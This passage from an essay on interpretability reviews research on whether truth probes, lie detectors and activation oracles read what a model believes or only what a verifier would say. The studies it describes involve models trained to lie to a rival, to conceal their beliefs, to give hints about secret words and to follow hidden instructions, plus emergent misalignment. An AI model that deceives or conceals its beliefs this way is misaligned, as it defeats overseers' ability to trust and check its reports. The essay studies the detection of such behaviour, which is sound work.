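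If Bob stands for the vault's checkers, these results are strong evidence that the middle-layer states don't represent Bob's verdict, but the states could still represent Alice's. The researchers made Alice right every time, and fine-tuning taught the models her answers, so "Alice would say yes" fits the probe's readings exactly as well as "yes is correct". Distinguishing the two would require questions that Alice gets wrong.

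### Labels that agree in training

Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe trained on Alice's questions could be learning either the correct answer or what the model will say. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this ambiguity in a game where a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained to find one is the same probe as one trained to find the other. With a rival they are always opposite, and therefore

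AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

One Gemma model learned from rewards to lie to the rival every time. At its final layer, probes trained on both ally and rival cases detected the truth with a score of 1.000. Probes trained only on ally cases scored 0.006 as detectors of the truth, averaged over three training runs, but 0.994 as detectors of the required answer. Taken alone, the 0.006 score could wrongly suggest that the model no longer represented the true bit.

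In another comparison, two probes each classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same rival cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Like plus and quus, they agreed on every case the researcher had used to check them but differed on cases outside that set.

The prompt in this game states the bit, so the successful probes may only have read a copy. Jayabahu so also had a Gemma model work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of case stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading something the model had computed. Here the model had instructions to lie and followed them only some of the time.

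Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then judge whether their answers were right. To separate correctness from the model's own opinion, Lu collected correct answers that a model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight tests, directions fitted only to correctness labels in one subject tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones in the other, with scores from 0.567 to 0.874.

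Lu concludes that a probe can transfer between subjects without measuring objective correctness. This is a problem for anyone who wants to detect errors, but it doesn't favour verdict content over world content. A model that wrongly takes 14 × 14 to be 197 should have a matching internal state, and if that state has world content, it is false. An experiment can distinguish world content from verdict content only where the model has the facts right.

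### Playing a character

A language model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth, and researchers can ask whether its internal states follow Aristotle's opinion. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models playing ten historical figures and five general types from the past. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether exists, which Darwin believed, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled a truth probe's scores so that ordinary falsehoods average 0 and ordinary truths average 1.

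With a suitable prompt, Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity every time, but its internal scores changed little. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged the fine-tuned models on these beliefs, the models defended them 14.2% of the time and often retracted a claim while staying in character. A more thorough method, which also trained models on self-descriptions written in character, raised the scores by 0.124, and these models defended the beliefs 62.3% of the time.

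The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely. Falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The false claims tested covered a wider range of subjects, and the models defended 56% of them.

The results for ordinary role-play suggest that the states represent the facts as the model has learned them, not the character's opinions. However, the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, far above ordinary falsehoods, but fine-tuning had added only 0.05 of that. The researchers also presented the statements as if a user had written them, so the scores weren't measured while the model was asserting them.

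von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used 8,916 answers that three models had written themselves, either as an ordinary assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. Many earlier probes told true answers from false ones when each followed the prompt that had produced it. But the prompt alone gave the answer away, so the researchers also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

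| What the probe learned from | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character's prompt | Right answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

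Most of the earlier probes seem to have tracked obedience at least as much as truth. The researchers trained the probe in the last row on data that included cases where truth and obedience conflict, and it also did well on the characters, which were not in its training data. This is good evidence that the model's activations distinguish the truth from both obedience and the character's opinion. As with Alice, though, the truth and the ordinary assistant's opinion never differed in these tests.

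Concealed beliefs appear to be harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports tests on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. A detector that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

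### Harder questions

A truth probe would be most useful on questions too hard for people, so it matters whether a probe trained on easy questions works on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues tested this by adding steps to the questions. A probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations carried the information, but along a different direction from the one that worked for shorter lists.

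Probes trained on a single arithmetic operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, also did much worse on equations with two operations, and worse again with three. In one version of the three-operation task, even a probe trained on that task scored 0.59. The model may not have worked out the answer there, in which case no probe could have found it.

Mallen and colleagues had more success with harder questions, but most of their hard questions were of the same kind as the easy ones, with larger numbers or less famous cities. Transfer therefore seems to depend on whether the model can use the same process for easy and hard questions. Both studies used models with at most 12 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

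### Asking another model

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations, whereas a probe answers only one. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained several on about a million examples. They added activations from the model under study to the oracle's own activations, then gave it a question in English. In some examples the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions or classified a text, for example as true or false, and in others it predicted the words that came before or after the activations.

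Another experiment tested the oracles on twenty Gemma models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

An oracle is the kind of reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted, and it has a similar weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that alone. Like the human simulator, it would then ignore how the model had interpreted the text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. When asked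 about details such as the person's favourite food, the oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

These successes show that the oracles can recover information that isn't in the prompt, but not whether a state represents a fact or somebody's opinion of it. An oracle that learned what "true" means from human-labelled statements could be reporting what people would label true. It also guesses when it lacks the information, because it was never trained to express uncertainty.

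### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games or judgments, so its states could not have acquired verdict content from human feedback. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the system that appeared to go beyond what human players knew. They showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions of this kind.

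A concept that had been available only to AlphaZero thus became one that people could recognise and use. If its content had depended on what experts could check at the time, the grandmasters would have had nothing to learn. It is less clear that they learned exactly what AlphaZero's states represent. There were only four players, and a player can solve more positions by learning a similar concept, just as the owners of the vault might learn to pick out jadeite by its weight.

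### Random networks and misleading labels

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found something similar in a language model with random weights. They gave it 300 texts from film reviews, and a probe on its activations predicted better than chance whether each was favourable. This is possible because different words produce different activations even in an untrained network, and some words are more common in favourable reviews.

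Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and attributing only the difference in results to training. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The control matters most when the prompt contains the answer, as in Jayabahu's original game, because a random network could carry a copy of a bit stated in the prompt. It is much less likely to compute which of two queues is longer.

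The labels given to a sparse autoencoder's features can mislead too. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands or millions. Another language model usually writes the labels after reading texts on which each feature is active, so a label depends on when the feature is active and not on what it does. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's experiments, this time on Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

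On one criterion, a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and changing it changes the role the concept plays in the output. Probes test only the first condition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for refusals. Activations that predict when a model will refuse a request may not cause the refusal. If changing them changes how often the model refuses, they do have an effect, but perhaps only on the kinds of prompt tested.

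Jayabahu's results show that a direction in a model's activations can identify the truth accurately yet have little effect on the model's answers. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, pushing the activations along a direction that identified the true bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model with instructions to lie, the direction that ranked the truth backwards influenced the answers more than the accurate one did. A state that contains information about the truth but has no effect on the model would fail Yetman's test for representation, although pushing activations in this way can miss subtler uses of the state. So we can't yet say that the accurate probe found the model's own representation of the bit.

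### Content where nobody can check

Suppose researchers stage thefts in a real vault with a guard inside. They find that the predictor's state tracks the diamond even when the camera misleads the checkers, and that changing the state changes what the system does to protect the diamond. These results would rule out the reading that the state represents what the checkers would say. They would not rule out the reading that it represents what the guard would say, because the guard was right every time. A team with better instruments could test that second reading by fooling the guard, perhaps with an excellent fake, but even if the state still tracked the real diamond, it might represent what that team would say.

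Each test can rule out the verdict of a weaker verifier, but not that of the best verifier available. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available methods cannot distinguish. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

We can conclude that the state also represents the diamond in cases nobody can check only if we assume that its content is the same there as in the cases people have checked. This assumption is about content, not accuracy. A thermometer that sticks in extreme cold still represents the temperature, but incorrectly. Similarly, lower reliability on harder questions does not by itself show that a state's content has changed.

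The state's origin can support the premise. If the guard's opinions played no part in training and the network has no information about the guard, it is hard to see how its state could represent what the guard would say. This argument works well for AlphaZero and for a predictor trained on video, but it is weaker for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what experts think.

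Researchers can also study how the network produces and uses the state without knowing the right answers. If the same components produce the state in checked and unchecked cases, and the rest of the network uses it in the same way, a change of content is less likely. Researchers can also record the state's readings on questions that nobody can answer yet. For instance, they could apply a truth probe to open conjectures in mathematics and wait for proofs. Accurate readings would support the premise, although the conjectures that people eventually settle may differ from those they never will.

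The main threat is that a direction found in one setting may carry different information in another. Poulis and colleagues found this with longer lists. Jayabahu took a probe that worked when the prompt stated the bit and applied it where a reward-trained Gemma model had to infer the bit. The probe's score fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on the second task reached 1.000. Training can have a similar effect. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the truth direction in the misaligned Llama model had turned far from its original position, so they trained a new probe for it. With the old probe, they could have mistaken a change in what the probe measured for a change in the model's beliefs.

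A network might also treat uncheckable questions differently because feedback has never corrected its answers to them. It could represent the facts on questions people can check and whatever sounds plausible on the rest. Researchers might be able to detect such a switch as a difference in the computation. But a follower of Kripke's sceptic can always describe a rival content that changes between checkable and uncheckable questions while the computation stays the same, and no experiment will rule that out. Choosing between the two contents then depends on what gives states their content, for example on whether the diamond explains the state's past success better than the rival does.

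The riskiness of the premise also depends on why nobody can check. If a fire has since destroyed the vault, the predictor formed its state before the fire, in the same way as on nights when a guard looked inside, and it is hard to see how the fire could have changed what that state represented. If the thief used a method that no human understands, the case already differed from those nights when the predictor formed its state, and the predictor may have reached that state by a process that researchers have never been able to test against the facts.
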